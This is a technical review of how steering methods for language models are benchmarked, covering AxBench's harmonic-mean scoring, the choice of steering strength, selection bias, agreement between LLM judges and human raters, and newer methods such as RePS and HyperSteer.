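If any rating is zero, the formula would divide by zero, and the overall score is defined as zero. For a reply rated 2 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency, the calculation is 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. The table compares the harmonic mean with the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, for a request about wrapping presents steered towards the Golden Gate Bridge:

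| Reply | C, I, F | Harmonic mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapping guide that works in the bridge | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mostly about the bridge, with a little on presents | 2, 1, 2 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| Slight on both presents and the bridge, but fluent | 1, 1, 2 | 1.2 | 1.33 |
| Slight on both, and awkwardly written | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fluent description of the bridge only | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
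| Perfect unsteered wrapping guide | 0, 2, 2 | 0 | 1.33 |

The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. The unsteered guide scores higher than the awkward reply that does a little of everything under the arithmetic mean (1.33 to 1), but lower under the harmonic mean (0 to 1). The harmonic mean is the better choice for a steering benchmark, because a method that leaves the model unchanged shouldn't get two thirds of the maximum score.

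The harmonic mean has its own drawback, because it is very sensitive to whether a rating is 0 or 1. A single reply can get only five overall scores: 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. If the other ratings are above zero, lowering one rating from 2 to 1 reduces the overall score by at most 0.5, while lowering it from 1 to 0 reduces the score by at least 1. If one judge rates a passing mention of San Francisco as 1 for the bridge concept and another rates it as 0, their overall scores for the same reply can differ by as much as 1.5.

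An unsteered reply scores zero only if it lacks the concept, as is usually the case with AxBench prompts but not with those of every benchmark. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) uses adapted AxBench ratings and a harmonic mean for 1,035 pairs of opposites, such as hardiness and helplessness. Its prompts concern the theme of each pair without favouring either side. One prompt asked for a post about whether people can change their socioeconomic circumstances, and the unsteered model wrote that they can with "hard work, determination, and access to opportunities". That already sounds like hardiness, so the reply might well score above zero. The researchers averaged the results of steering towards each side of a pair, which limits this advantage because the same reply would score badly for helplessness. Even so, a steering score on prompts like these is hard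 to interpret without the unsteered model's score for comparison.

### Why the order of averaging matters

AxBench computes the harmonic mean of each reply's ratings and then averages over replies. Averaging each rating over replies first and then taking the harmonic mean can give a very different result.

Suppose half of a method's replies are fluent descriptions of the bridge (2, 0, 2) and the other half are ordinary wrapping guides (0, 2, 2). Each reply scores 0, and so does the method if those scores are averaged. If the ratings are averaged first, they come to 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency, and their harmonic mean is 3 / (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.2. A method that never produced a usable reply would then get the same score as one whose every reply was rated (1, 1, 2).

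Other mixtures of replies have the same average ratings. If half of the replies are perfect (2, 2, 2) and half are fluent but irrelevant (0, 0, 2), the average overall score is 1. The same three averages are therefore compatible with overall scores of 0, 1 and 1.2, so a reader can't work out the AxBench score from them alone. Averaging the ratings before combining them never gives a lower score than combining them for each reply and then averaging. The difference is largest when a method does well on different ratings in different replies.

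This also limits what a plot of average ratings can show. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) plots the concept score on one axis and quality, the harmonic mean of the instruction and fluency scores, on the other. A method in the middle of both axes may produce replies that are moderately good in both respects, or it may alternate between good answers that lack the concept and replies that express the concept but answer nothing.

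### Other ways to combine the ratings

Robertson and colleagues use the arithmetic mean of the concept and coherence scores. One advantage is that the order of averaging makes no difference. The disadvantage is that a perfectly coherent reply without the concept scores 50 out of 100, so a good unsteered model starts at roughly 50. The prompts for apathy averaged 63.68, only about 14 points above that baseline.

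Robertson and colleagues also use the arithmetic mean to search for the best strength, so the choice of rule affects which replies the steered model produces. Suppose one strength gives a concept score of 100 and a coherence score of 40, while a lower strength gives 65 for both. The arithmetic means are 70 and 65, so the search selects the higher strength, even though its text is often confused. The harmonic means are 57 and 65, which favour the lower strength. When comparing judges, the researchers switched to a third rule, concept times coherence divided by 100. This gives 40 and 42, which narrowly favours the lower strength.

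They at first included a third rating, for whether the reply answered the question, but dropped it because it rose and fell with coherence at the strengths their search selected. Dropping it is reasonable with their coherence rubric, which already refers to the question, but would be riskier with AxBench's fluency rating, where the judge should ignore relevance. Castillo and colleagues use AxBench's ratings but leave out the instruction rating when choosing the strength at which to test a method against adversarial prompts. They choose the strength with the highest harmonic mean of concept and fluency. A fluent description of the bridge that ignores the presents would get the maximum of 2 under this rule, but 0 under AxBench's.

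Deshpande and colleagues add a measure of diversity. The steered model's replies need to vary for their purpose, since a classifier learns little from near-identical examples, and rating replies one at a time can't detect repetition across them. They measure diversity within a reply by how varied its vocabulary is. Across a set of replies, they measure how much the text shrinks when compressed, since repetitive text compresses well, and how many of its four-word sequences are distinct.

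These measures have different scales, so the researchers rescaled each one to run from 0 for the lowest value to 1 for the highest, then took the harmonic mean. A setting's score therefore depends on which other settings it is compared with. A setting that is worst on any one measure gets zero overall, even if its text was acceptable.

Deshpande and colleagues tested their rule against a practical outcome, which is unusual. For each concept, they generated training data at 28 combinations of method and strength, trained a classifier on each dataset, and measured how well it detected real examples. The concept score alone was a bad guide, since classifiers trained on the most strongly steered text tended to do worse. For unfaithfulness (claims that the source text doesn't support), the harmonic mean of concept and coherence had a correlation of −0.05 with classifier performance. Adding four-word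 diversity raised the correlation to 0.27.

That is a modest improvement, and coherence alone did much better, at 0.60. The three-part rule's advantage is that it correlated positively with performance for every concept, whereas the simpler rules were inconsistent. In a follow-up for unfaithfulness that steered a single layer instead of all of them, the rule's correlation rose to between 0.62 and 0.65 over 24 settings. With so few settings per concept, this is fair evidence that diversity is worth measuring when the output will be training data, but offers little evidence on whether a chatbot's steering score should include it.

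### How scores change with strength

As steering strength rises, a typical sequence for the bridge and the presents might look like this:

| Strength | Reply | C, I, F | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Ordinary wrapping guide | 0, 2, 2 | 0 |
| Low | Guide with a passing mention of San Francisco | 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 |
| Medium | Guide that compares the ribbon to the bridge's cables | 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
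| High | Description of the bridge as a gift to the city | 2, 1, 2 | 1.5 |
| Very high | Description of the bridge only | 2, 0, 2 | 0 |
| Extreme | A few words repeated without end | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The instruction score falls because the steering vector weakens the other information in each activation, including what the model has computed about the request. Most language models rescale activations to a standard size as they enter each layer, so adding a large vector shrinks everything else in proportion. The concept score rises at first because later layers receive a clearer signal for the concept. At extreme strengths, the activations no longer resemble any from the model's training, and the text can become too incoherent to express the concept, which lowers the concept score. In AxBench, this drop appeared at the earlier layers.

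The overall score is therefore zero at both ends and highest somewhere between them. The sequence in the table is idealised, and many vectors never produce the good reply in the middle. Their concept score may rise noticeably only after the instruction score has collapsed, so no strength gives a high overall score.

Deshpande and colleagues found the same trade-off in two OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Greater steering strength correlated with higher concept scores and lower coherence. Diversity across replies also fell sharply in seven of the eight combinations of model and concept, with correlations as low as −0.93. The exception was sycophancy in the smaller model, at +0.73. These correlations measure linear trends, so they can't show where a score peaks. The resulting classifiers often did best at a moderate strength.

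The peak can also lie outside the range of strengths tested. Cowley and colleagues made vectors for individual temperatures in degrees Celsius and found that the vectors' effect in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was still rising at the highest strength they tried. The best scores for these vectors averaged between 0.19 and 0.50, depending on the layer, and might have been higher at greater strengths. Vectors for words such as "snow" and "steam" averaged between 1.09 and 1.70.

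The shape of the peak also varies by concept. Robertson and colleagues searched over layer and strength for 20 concepts and found that some had a broad peak, where many settings worked about equally well, while others had a narrow one, where a small change in either setting sharply lowered the score. A narrow peak is easy to miss, so a low score may mean that the experimenter didn't find the right setting rather than that the vector is bad. They argue that benchmarks often confuse these two causes.

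They also shortened the search by trying only the 15 layers where the activation differences for a concept agreed most closely in direction. On average, it then took 8.2 trials instead of 13.7 to get within 5% of the best score found, and the best score itself barely changed. However, scores dropped noticeably for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by as much as 10.8 points.

### Four ways to choose a strength

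In AxBench, Wu and colleagues state that they chose the best strength for each method "independently for every concept", using five instructions, and computed the final score from the replies to the other five. Later accounts of this procedure differ. For example, Robertson and colleagues discuss AxBench among studies that typically use one layer, one strength, or a small set of both for all concepts. AxBench does fix the layers, but its strength can vary by concept.

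The weakness of this rule is that the choice rests on only five replies at each strength. Suppose each reply scores either 1.5 or 0, and that one strength succeeds 60% of the time and another 40%. With five replies at each strength and ties settled by a coin toss, the rule would pick the worse one about a quarter of the time. The score on the other five instructions would still be a fair estimate of how well the whole procedure works, including its wrong choices of strength, but it would be lower, on average, than the score at the best strength.

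Scherbakov and colleagues used one strength for all concepts. They tested three strengths at each layer in the middle third of three models, and report the best combination of layer and strength for each model. Using one strength is closer to how someone might use steering in a product, where tuning every concept separately would be slow, but it penalises concepts that need an unusual strength. To make one strength more widely applicable, they set it as a fraction of the typical size of the model's activations at that layer.

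Scherbakov and colleagues' best settings scored 1.24 for Qwen3 8B, 1.27 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.18 for Gemma 2 9B. On the same Gemma model, AxBench's DiffMean vectors scored at most 0.322, even though each concept had its own strength. Both sets of vectors are differences between means, so the choice of strength evidently isn't the main reason for the gap. Scherbakov and colleagues made each vector from 2,000 stories and tested more layers. More importantly, their prompts were about the theme of the concept, so the model could express the concept while answering the prompt, whereas in AxBench the model mostly has to express the concept in a reply about something else.

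Cowley and colleagues score each vector at up to 15 strengths and keep the highest result. Robertson and colleagues do something similar with up to 50 combinations of layer and strength, using an optimiser that picks new combinations based on earlier results. Keeping the highest result shows whether any good setting exists, but not whether a user would find it or whether the result would hold on new prompts.

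Castillo and colleagues ran 12 strengths and plotted the results for all of them to compare steering vectors with Mancelle-3B, a model they trained from scratch with a separate input for steering signals. The plots show that DiffMean on a similar model, Pythia 2.8B, came close to Mancelle's concept score only at strengths where the quality of the replies had collapsed, which a table of the highest concept scores would not have shown.

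A curve also lets readers compare methods at the strengths they care about, such as low strengths for a subtle change of tone or high ones for generating unusual training data. But two curves may cross, with one method better for light steering and the other for heavy steering. Ranking the methods overall then requires deciding which matters more. Among the later benchmarks, SteerScope reports curves, while FaithSteer-BENCH tests methods at a fixed operating point.

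### The bias from choosing and scoring on the same replies

Taking the best score across all steering strengths makes a method look better than it is. Each score varies with which instructions happened to be in the test and how the judge rated each reply, so the highest score is usually high partly by chance.

A simplified case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a method has 14 strengths that are all equally good, and that every reply independently has an even chance of scoring 1.5 or 0. The true average score is 0.75 at every strength. An experimenter who picks the best-looking strength would report the following scores on average:

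| How the experimenter chooses and scores | Average reported score |
|---|---|
| For each concept, on the same 5 replies | 1.29 |
| For each concept, on the same 100 replies | 0.88 |
| Once for 500 concepts, on the same 2,500 replies | 0.78 |
| Any of these choices, scored on new replies | 0.75 |

Testing more concepts doesn't remove the bias in the first row. When the experimenter picks a setting separately for each concept, each concept's score is too high on average, and so is the mean across concepts. AxBench avoids this by splitting its instructions into two sets of five. Scherbakov and colleagues picked one setting per model, using nearly 50,000 replies at each setting, so the bias should be small even without a split.

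The real bias is usually smaller than in this example because some strengths are clearly too bad to be chosen, and replies to the same instruction at neighbouring strengths tend to succeed or fail together. But it still depends on how many strengths are tested and how few replies support each score, so it can distort comparisons between experiments of different sizes. Cowley and colleagues handled this well. They tested Gemma with 15 strengths and 12 prompts, but used 9 strengths and 6 prompts for two larger models to save computation. Before comparing the models, they recalculated Gemma's scores using only the same 9 strengths and 6 prompts.

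The bias matters most in comparisons with prompting. A prompt has no strength to tune, and AxBench uses one generated prompt for each concept. If steering kept the best of 14 scores while prompting had one attempt, steering would have an advantage unrelated to its quality. A fair comparison would then also keep the best score from 14 differently worded prompts.

Robertson and colleagues show how much a prompt's wording can affect its score. They had GPT-5 write five prompts for each concept from a short definition, and tested each prompt on 100 questions. Averaged over all 20 concepts, the best prompt scored 3.3 points higher than the mean of the five. The gap was 0.4 points for references to Google products and 12.7 for apathy. Part of this gap reflects real differences between prompts and part is luck, so the researchers call the best-of-five score an optimistic upper bound. Their best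 steering scores are optimistic for the same reason, because the search selects settings using the same questions it scores them on.

The main reference line, however, is the average of the five prompts. The researchers found that steering matched or beat this line for some concepts and stayed meaningfully below it for others, even after a long search. The losses are more convincing than the wins, because steering was scored on the best of up to 50 attempts and prompting only on its average. Where steering still lost, prompting is probably better, whereas a narrow win for steering could come from the selection alone. The researchers treat prompting as a reference point and not as a competitor.

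The same caution applies to the classifiers trained by Deshpande and colleagues. They tuned their general design on separate validation prompts, which protects against one source of bias. They report that the best steering setting produced a better classifier than prompting for three of the four concepts. But they picked that setting from 28 per concept by its result on the final test, and compared it with a single prompting run. Luck is unlikely to explain the result for unfaithfulness, where 19 of the 28 settings beat prompting, but it is a more plausible explanation for hallucination, where only 2 did.

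## Do the automatic scores match human judgement?

Scores like AxBench's come from an LLM judge, so they are useful only if the judge rates text roughly as people would. Several research groups have tested this on steered outputs. Judges agreed well with people about whether a concept was present, fairly well about fluency, and less well about whether a reply followed the request. Most of the tests were small, though, and good agreement for one judge model, rubric or group of raters doesn't guarantee it for another.

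### Four checks on steered text

Researchers mainly report agreement in two ways. A *correlation* measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. It ignores constant differences, so a judge that always gives one point more than people do can still have a correlation of 1. *Kappa* measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

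kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Identical ratings give a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

The table below compares four checks of automatic scores against human judgement. Yang and colleagues describe the check for AxBench and reuse its rubrics and judge in their own benchmark, SteerScope. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks the judge for SteerEval, a benchmark with concepts at three levels of detail. Macocco and colleagues adapt AxBench's rubrics for a different judge. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026), which presents a new steering method, includes a small check.

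| Ratings checked | Judge model | People | Outputs | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench | GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 30 each | Correlation 0.58 | Correlation 0.57 |
| SteerEval, concept only | GPT-4.1 mini | – | 432 | Correlation 0.87 | – |
| Adapted AxBench rubrics | OLMo 2 32B | 6 | 1,200 | Kappa 0.78 for concept, 0.62 for fluency, 0.46 for instruction | Kappa 0.82 |
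| MetaSteer | GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 50 | Intraclass correlation of about 0.70 | – |

The AxBench check used outputs from six methods applied at layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Yang and colleagues take the close match between the two correlations as support for using the judge, but the support is weak because the human raters often disagreed.

If each person's rating is a shared view plus their own random error, a correlation of 0.57 between two people's ratings means that each person's ratings have a correlation of √0.57, or about 0.75, with the shared view. A perfect judge would always give the shared view, so its correlation with individual people would also be about 0.75. The actual judge's correlation with individual people is 0.58, so on the same assumptions its correlation with the shared view is about 0.58 / 0.75 = 0.77. The judge is therefore about as reliable as one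 human rater, and the raters don't agree very well with each other.

The sample is also small. With 30 outputs, a measured correlation of 0.58 is compatible with a true value from about 0.28 to 0.78, though having five raters narrows that range somewhat. A single figure for all three ratings also doesn't show whether the correlation differs between them.

AxBench averages scores over thousands of replies, so its averages can be accurate even if individual scores contain a lot of random error. But averaging doesn't remove an error that favours one method over another. A judge's scores could correlate fairly well with people's and still contain this kind of error.

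SteerEval's agreement with human judgement looks much better, partly because it was measured only for the concept score. Xu and colleagues sampled outputs for every concept from all the methods they compared. The correlation between automatic and human scores was 0.83 for broad aims such as expressing autonomy, 0.84 for a particular manner of expressing them, and 0.95 for concrete requirements such as using the word "self-authored". A text search could check many of the concrete requirements, so the close agreement on them isn't surprising. *Play Favorites* (2025) found a similar pattern outside steering, where judges matched people better on qualities that people agreed on.

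The SteerEval check left out the instruction and fluency scores, which fall when a method steers too hard. Its result therefore supports the claim that a method expresses a concept, but not that it does so without damaging the reply. Xu and colleagues advise treating all their scores as approximate.

Jafari and colleagues report an intraclass correlation, which is stricter than an ordinary correlation because it also falls if one rater consistently gives higher scores than the other. A value of 0.70 is respectable, but with only one human rater, we can't know whether a second person would have agreed with the first.

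### Where the judge and people disagreed

Macocco and colleagues ran the largest of the four checks, as part of a study of how steering affects text quality. They used four models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each in base and instruction-tuned versions. They tested prompting, LoRA fine-tuning and three steering methods, as well as the models with no intervention. Two of the steering methods were contrastive activation addition and the method Li and colleagues used for truthfulness. The third, Linear AcT, learns a linear map that moves the activations of texts without the concept towards those of texts with it.

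To test concept injection, the researchers chose 60 concepts, such as "carrot", "golf" and the broader "vegetable". The models responded to 100 short, vague prompts, such as "Describe a place" and "Tell a secret". The researchers collected 1,000 replies of up to 100 tokens for each combination of concept, method and model. They tested concept removal with prompts designed to draw out toxic text.

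The six researchers then rated 1,200 of the injection replies and 200 of the removal replies, using the judge's instructions. They did not know which model or method had produced each reply. The table shows how far their ratings were from the judge's on the 0-to-2 scale (the injection counts add up to 1,188, not 1,200). This version of kappa counts a two-point difference as twice as bad as a one-point difference.

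| Rating | Kappa | Same | One point apart | Two points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept injection | 0.78 | 992 | 141 | 55 |
| Fluency | 0.62 | 1,004 | 169 | 15 |
| Instruction | 0.46 | 817 | 326 | 45 |
| Concept removal | 0.86 | 172 | 28 | 0 |

The judge matched people slightly more often on fluency than on concept injection, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is lower for fluency. The fluency ratings varied less, so more agreement would be expected by chance. Raw agreement can therefore be misleading, because if nearly every reply is fluent, a judge that always gives full marks will usually be right.

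On concept injection, the judge and the person differed by two points on 55 replies, with one giving a 0 and the other a 2. These are only about 5% of the replies, but they matter because a 0 for the concept makes AxBench's overall score zero.

In 176 of the instruction ratings, the person gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2. Most of those the researchers looked at were replies that only restated or elaborated on the request. When the prompt was "Explain a belief", for instance, one model defined the word, beginning "A belief is a deep, personal conviction or opinion". The judge treated this as a good answer, but the researchers wanted an explanation of a particular belief. Under the printed rubric, a reply that merely specifies the instruction further should get a 1, so the judge was probably not following it.

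If those 176 cases counted as agreement, the judge and people would match on 84% of the instruction ratings, about the same as for the other two. The error may be less common in AxBench, where the requests are more specific than "Explain a belief". It could still distort a ranking if some methods produce more of these replies than others. A model that steering has barely changed might well answer a vague prompt with a definition, while a strongly steered model might write about carrots. Scoring the definitions too highly would then favour weak steering.

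The researchers agreed closely with each other, averaging a kappa of 0.82 on another 30 replies that they all rated. This makes their check more informative than AxBench's, because the lack of a common standard among raters can't explain the judge's weaker agreement with them on instructions and fluency. But they had designed the study together, and other readers might agree less.

The judge's safety training also often stopped it from returning an instruction score for replies to prompts designed to produce toxic text. If this happens more often with the most toxic replies, averaging the remaining scores makes a method look better than it is.

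AxBench asks its judge to explain each rating before giving it. Macocco and colleagues asked for the rating first, which brought their judge closer to the human ratings and reduced the tokens used per rating from about 150 to 10. They tested only one judge model, so asking for the rating first may not be best for others.

### Which people the judge agrees with

Agreement also depends on who the human raters are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared a judge's scores for 1,600 text summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlations were between 0.43 and 0.61 for the experts, but only between 0.03 and 0.07 for the crowdworkers. Making the judge model 64 times larger didn't remove this difference.

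The crowdworkers' average ratings were reliable, so they weren't just careless. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the judge's did, so experts and crowdworkers seem to have valued different things. This undermines the calculation for AxBench above, which assumed that all people share one view. Correcting for random error can't show whether another group would have a different view.

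*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) used raters from outside the research team to check a steering judge. It steered models towards explaining things by analogy and compared a literal, a steered and a prompted reply for each of 30 concepts. Fifteen people in the US, recruited online, rated the quality of the analogies without knowing which condition each reply came from. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.64 on a statistic similar to kappa.

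On average, the human raters gave the prompted replies 3.80, the steered ones 3.16 and the literal ones 1.32. They chose a prompted reply as their favourite 54% of the time and a steered one 33% of the time. These results support ranking prompting above steering without relying on an LLM judge, though only for one kind of concept. Comparing rankings also tests a benchmark more directly than correlating scores for individual replies, because a benchmark's main purpose is to rank methods.

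The judge in that study, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, also rated fluency and instruction-following. Human ratings of the analogies correlated about twice as strongly with the judge's analogy rating as with the other two. This is good evidence that the analogy rating measured the analogies themselves and not just the quality of the writing.

### Cheaper measures

An LLM judge is expensive for a study with hundreds of thousands of replies, so Macocco and colleagues tested whether simpler measures could replace it. Some use *embeddings*, vectors that represent the meaning of a text, so texts on similar topics have similar vectors. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the judge's rating. A rank correlation of 1 means the measure and the judge put the combinations of model and method in the same order.

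| Cheap measure | What it calculates | Judge's rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept similarity | Similarity between the embeddings of the concept's name and the reply | Concept injection | 0.97 |
| Toxicity classifier | Share of replies that a small classifier labels as harmless | Concept removal | 0.96 |
| Instruction similarity | Similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the reply | Instruction | 0.83 |
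| Type-token ratio | Number of different words divided by total number of words | Fluency | 0.81 |
| Perplexity | How hard the reply is for another language model to predict | Fluency | 0 |

The first two measures look like good substitutes for the judge when ranking methods, but the correlations measure agreement with the judge, not with people. They also come from only 48 averages, one for each combination of model and method, and averages hide most of the errors on individual replies.

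Concept similarity is less reliable for a single reply. It averaged 0.07 for replies that the judge rated 0 for the concept, 0.20 for those rated 1 and 0.39 for those rated 2. Scores varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 0.08, 0.13 and 0.15. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a random reply rated 2 would have a higher similarity than a random reply rated 1 only about 82% of the time. The measure can therefore show that one method expresses concepts more than another, but it is a poor way to compare two individual replies.

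Instruction similarity has the same weakness as the judge. One reply to "Describe a sound" was a long definition of sound in general, with a similarity of 0.66, the highest of the examples Macocco and colleagues list. A reply that defines the words of the prompt has an embedding close to the prompt's. Part of the 0.83 correlation may therefore come from an error both measures share, so the correlation isn't independent evidence that either is right.

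Sometimes only the similarity measure was wrong. An unsteered model responded to "Tell a secret" with "I don't have secrets to share." Refusals like this score high on similarity because they repeat the words of the request, but the judge gave them low instruction scores.

Other measures showed side effects of successful steering. As the concept score rose, a method's replies to different prompts became more alike, and their mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech moved further from the unsteered model's. Some of this is unavoidable, since replies about carrots will have a lot in common. But the researchers found that some of it came from models repeating the concept's name over and over.

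### Why perplexity fails

Perplexity is a common check on fluency in steering papers. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log P(each token, given the earlier ones))

A perplexity of 4 means the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if choosing between four equally likely ones. Macocco and colleagues calculated perplexity with a separate model, a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, because steering might distort the steered model's own probabilities.

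Predictability often fails to distinguish fluent text from broken text, contrary to the usual assumption, and the examples below show why. Macocco and colleagues report the perplexity and the similarity to the concept "carrot", and the type-token ratio comes from counting the words.

| Text | Perplexity | Concept similarity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", repeated six times | 4.29 | 0.600 | 0.17 |
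| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 | 0.542 | 0.58 |
| A fact about London's finances and population | 14.41 | −0.001 | 1.00 |
| The opening of a story about a rabbit | 17.47 | 0.224 | 0.90 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.699 | 0.86 |

The repeated text has the lowest perplexity because, after a few repetitions, the model can predict each new "carrot" almost perfectly. Ranking the texts by low perplexity, as a measure of fluency, would therefore put the worst one first. The question at the bottom is grammatical, but it has the highest perplexity because it is short and puts "carrot" in an unusual place. Fine-tuned models also tended to write in a more elaborate style, which raised their perplexity even when the text was good. Because perplexity made some bad text look fluent and some good text look bad, it had no overall correlation with the judge's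 fluency ratings.

Concept similarity doesn't penalise the repetition either, and is higher for the repeated text than for the sensible sentences about carrots. This is acceptable for a concept measure, since AxBench's concept rubric also ignores grammar, but experimenters then need a separate measure of fluency.

The type-token ratio detects repetition. It worked well in this study because successful steering often produced text such as "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", and such repetition was a major cause of low fluency. But the ratio depends only on which words appear and how often, so putting the words of a good reply in random order would ruin the reply without changing its ratio. The ratio is also hard to compare between texts of different lengths, because common words such as "the" recur and longer texts therefore tend to have lower ratios.

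The ratio may therefore stop tracking fluency once steering methods no longer produce repetition. Macocco and colleagues acknowledge that future methods might affect fluency more subtly. They also suggest training steering methods to increase the ratio. That could reduce repetition, but a method could also raise the ratio by producing nonsensical sentences with unusual words, so the experimenter would need a different measure to check the result.

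### When one model writes the examples and judges the results

In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini writes the training examples and also rates the steered replies. Jafari and colleagues note that using one model for both tasks is common in steering research. This could favour some methods over others. Suppose GPT-4o-mini applies an unusual standard for what counts as a reference to sensory experience, both when writing examples and when rating replies. A supervised method would learn that standard from the examples and get higher ratings for meeting it. A prompt written by GPT-4o-mini could also carry over the standard. An SAE feature chosen only by its description would not have this advantage.

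Macocco and colleagues divided the work between model families. A Mistral model wrote the training sentences, an OLMo model judged the replies, and the concept prompts were fixed templates such as "You are an expert of X". Prompting and fine-tuning still beat steering when the task was to add a concept, so AxBench's main finding is unlikely to be an artefact of using one model for everything. However, they didn't test SAEs, so their results can't show whether using one model contributed to the low SAE scores. Different model families might also share some preferences, which only human ratings would reveal.

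Judges may also mark replies down for stopping at the token limit. AxBench's fluency rubric tells the judge to ignore completeness, but a judge doesn't always follow its rubric. When Macocco and colleagues raised the limit from 100 to 300 tokens, the relative differences in their measures hardly changed, so the limit probably doesn't much bias comparisons between methods.

### Comparing scores from different judges

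Scores are harder to compare across papers that use different judges. AxBench and SteerScope use GPT-4o-mini with a scale from 0 to 2, while SteerEval uses GPT-4.1 mini with a scale from 0 to 4. Doubling an AxBench score doesn't make it comparable with a SteerEval score, because the rubrics also differ and the scale itself can affect the ratings. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) collected ratings from people and LLMs on three scales across six benchmarks, none of them about steering. The choice of scale substantially changed how well people and LLMs agreed, and agreement was highest overall on a scale from 0 to 5. Agreement between a judge and people on one scale is therefore only partial evidence that they would agree on another.

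The most direct way to measure how much the choice of judge affects scores is to have several judges score the same outputs. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) did this for a different task, deciding whether two records describe the same thing. Two people rated the pairs and agreed almost perfectly. Kappa between each judge and the average of the two people's ratings was 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.7. All three judges agreed well with the human ratings, but the differences are large enough that a paper comparing a new method with published scores should rescore the old outputs with the judge it uses for the new ones.

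In the same study, the three judges' rank correlations with people's ratings were between 0.86 and 0.92 over all the pairs. But with one kind of prompt, the correlations for matching pairs alone were only between 0.23 and 0.41. A judge can do well overall by separating matches from non-matches, even if it rates the matches poorly.

A steering judge might likewise be good at separating working replies from broken ones but bad at comparing two replies that both work. The checks by Xu and colleagues and by Macocco and colleagues mixed outputs from strong and weak methods, so their overall figures could hide this weakness. It would matter most when comparing the best methods, because fewer of their replies are obvious failures. SteerScope relies less on the judge by also using established benchmarks for particular tasks and, where possible, fixed rules that give the same score every time.

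## Do newer methods beat prompting on AxBench?

Some newer methods beat prompting on small models. In January 2025, Wu and colleagues concluded that steering was "far behind" prompting. Three later methods, HyperSteer, PSR and FLAS, have since scored slightly higher than prompting on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. All three do more than add one fixed vector at one layer. In a test on larger Gemma 3 models, prompting still clearly beat the best steering method. Researchers also dispute why sparse autoencoders (SAEs) score low on AxBench, and badly chosen features may be part of the reason.

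### RePS

AxBench's plain supervised steering vector is trained only on replies that contain the concept. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS (reference-free preference steering), which trains on pairs of replies to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. For example, one pair for the concept of biochemical compounds answers the question of what a fixed asset is in finance. The reply with the concept compares the asset to a protein structure, while the other just defines it. Each concept has 72 such pairs.

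For each pair, the method adds the vector and computes

D₁ = β × (average log-probability per token of the concept reply) − (average log-probability per token of the ordinary reply)

Training raises D₁, which makes the concept reply more likely relative to the ordinary one. The weight β is the gap between the two replies' log-probabilities in the unsteered model, with a minimum of 1. An unsteered model would rarely compare a fixed asset to a protein, so β is usually large and training concentrates on making the concept reply more likely.

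A second quantity, D₂, does the reverse. The method removes any part of each activation that points along the vector, and training then makes the ordinary reply the more likely one. The loss combines the two:

loss = −log σ(D₁) − log σ(D₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is low only if adding the vector favours the concept reply and removing it favours the ordinary reply.

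An earlier preference method, BiPO, measures each reply's probability relative to its probability under the unsteered model, which keeps the steered model close to the unsteered one. The RePS researchers argue that this is a mistake, because the unsteered model would almost never write the concept reply. At layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, BiPO vectors scored 0.217, compared with 0.892 for RePS vectors.

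RePS also picks a random steering strength at each training step so that the vector works across a range of strengths. The random strengths and a search over training settings seem to have mattered more than training on preference pairs. AxBench's original supervised vector scored 0.024 at the same layer. With random strengths and tuned settings, a vector trained only to make concept replies more likely scored 0.788, and training on preference pairs raised that to 0.892. The 0.788 vector also beat ReFT-r1 (0.630) without being trained for detection, which weakens the suggestion that ReFT-r1 steers well because it learns detection and steering together.

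### HyperSteer

RePS has to train a new vector for every concept. HyperSteer (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, June 2025) trains one network on many concepts, and the network can then produce a vector for a new concept from a text description. The network also takes the user's request as input, so the vector can differ between requests.

*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network as a modified copy of the model it steers, with added attention connections in every layer. The network is about as large as that model, with 2.6 billion parameters for the smaller Gemma 2 and 9.2 billion for the larger. It runs once, before the reply begins, so it makes processing the prompt more than three times slower but hardly affects how fast the model writes its reply.

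On the larger model, HyperSteer scored 1.091 for concepts from its training and 0.934 for new ones.

### PSR

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) treat a prompt as a kind of activation steering because it also changes the model's activations. To measure the change, they take a reply the model wrote under a steering prompt, run the model over it with and without that prompt, and compute the difference in activations at each token.

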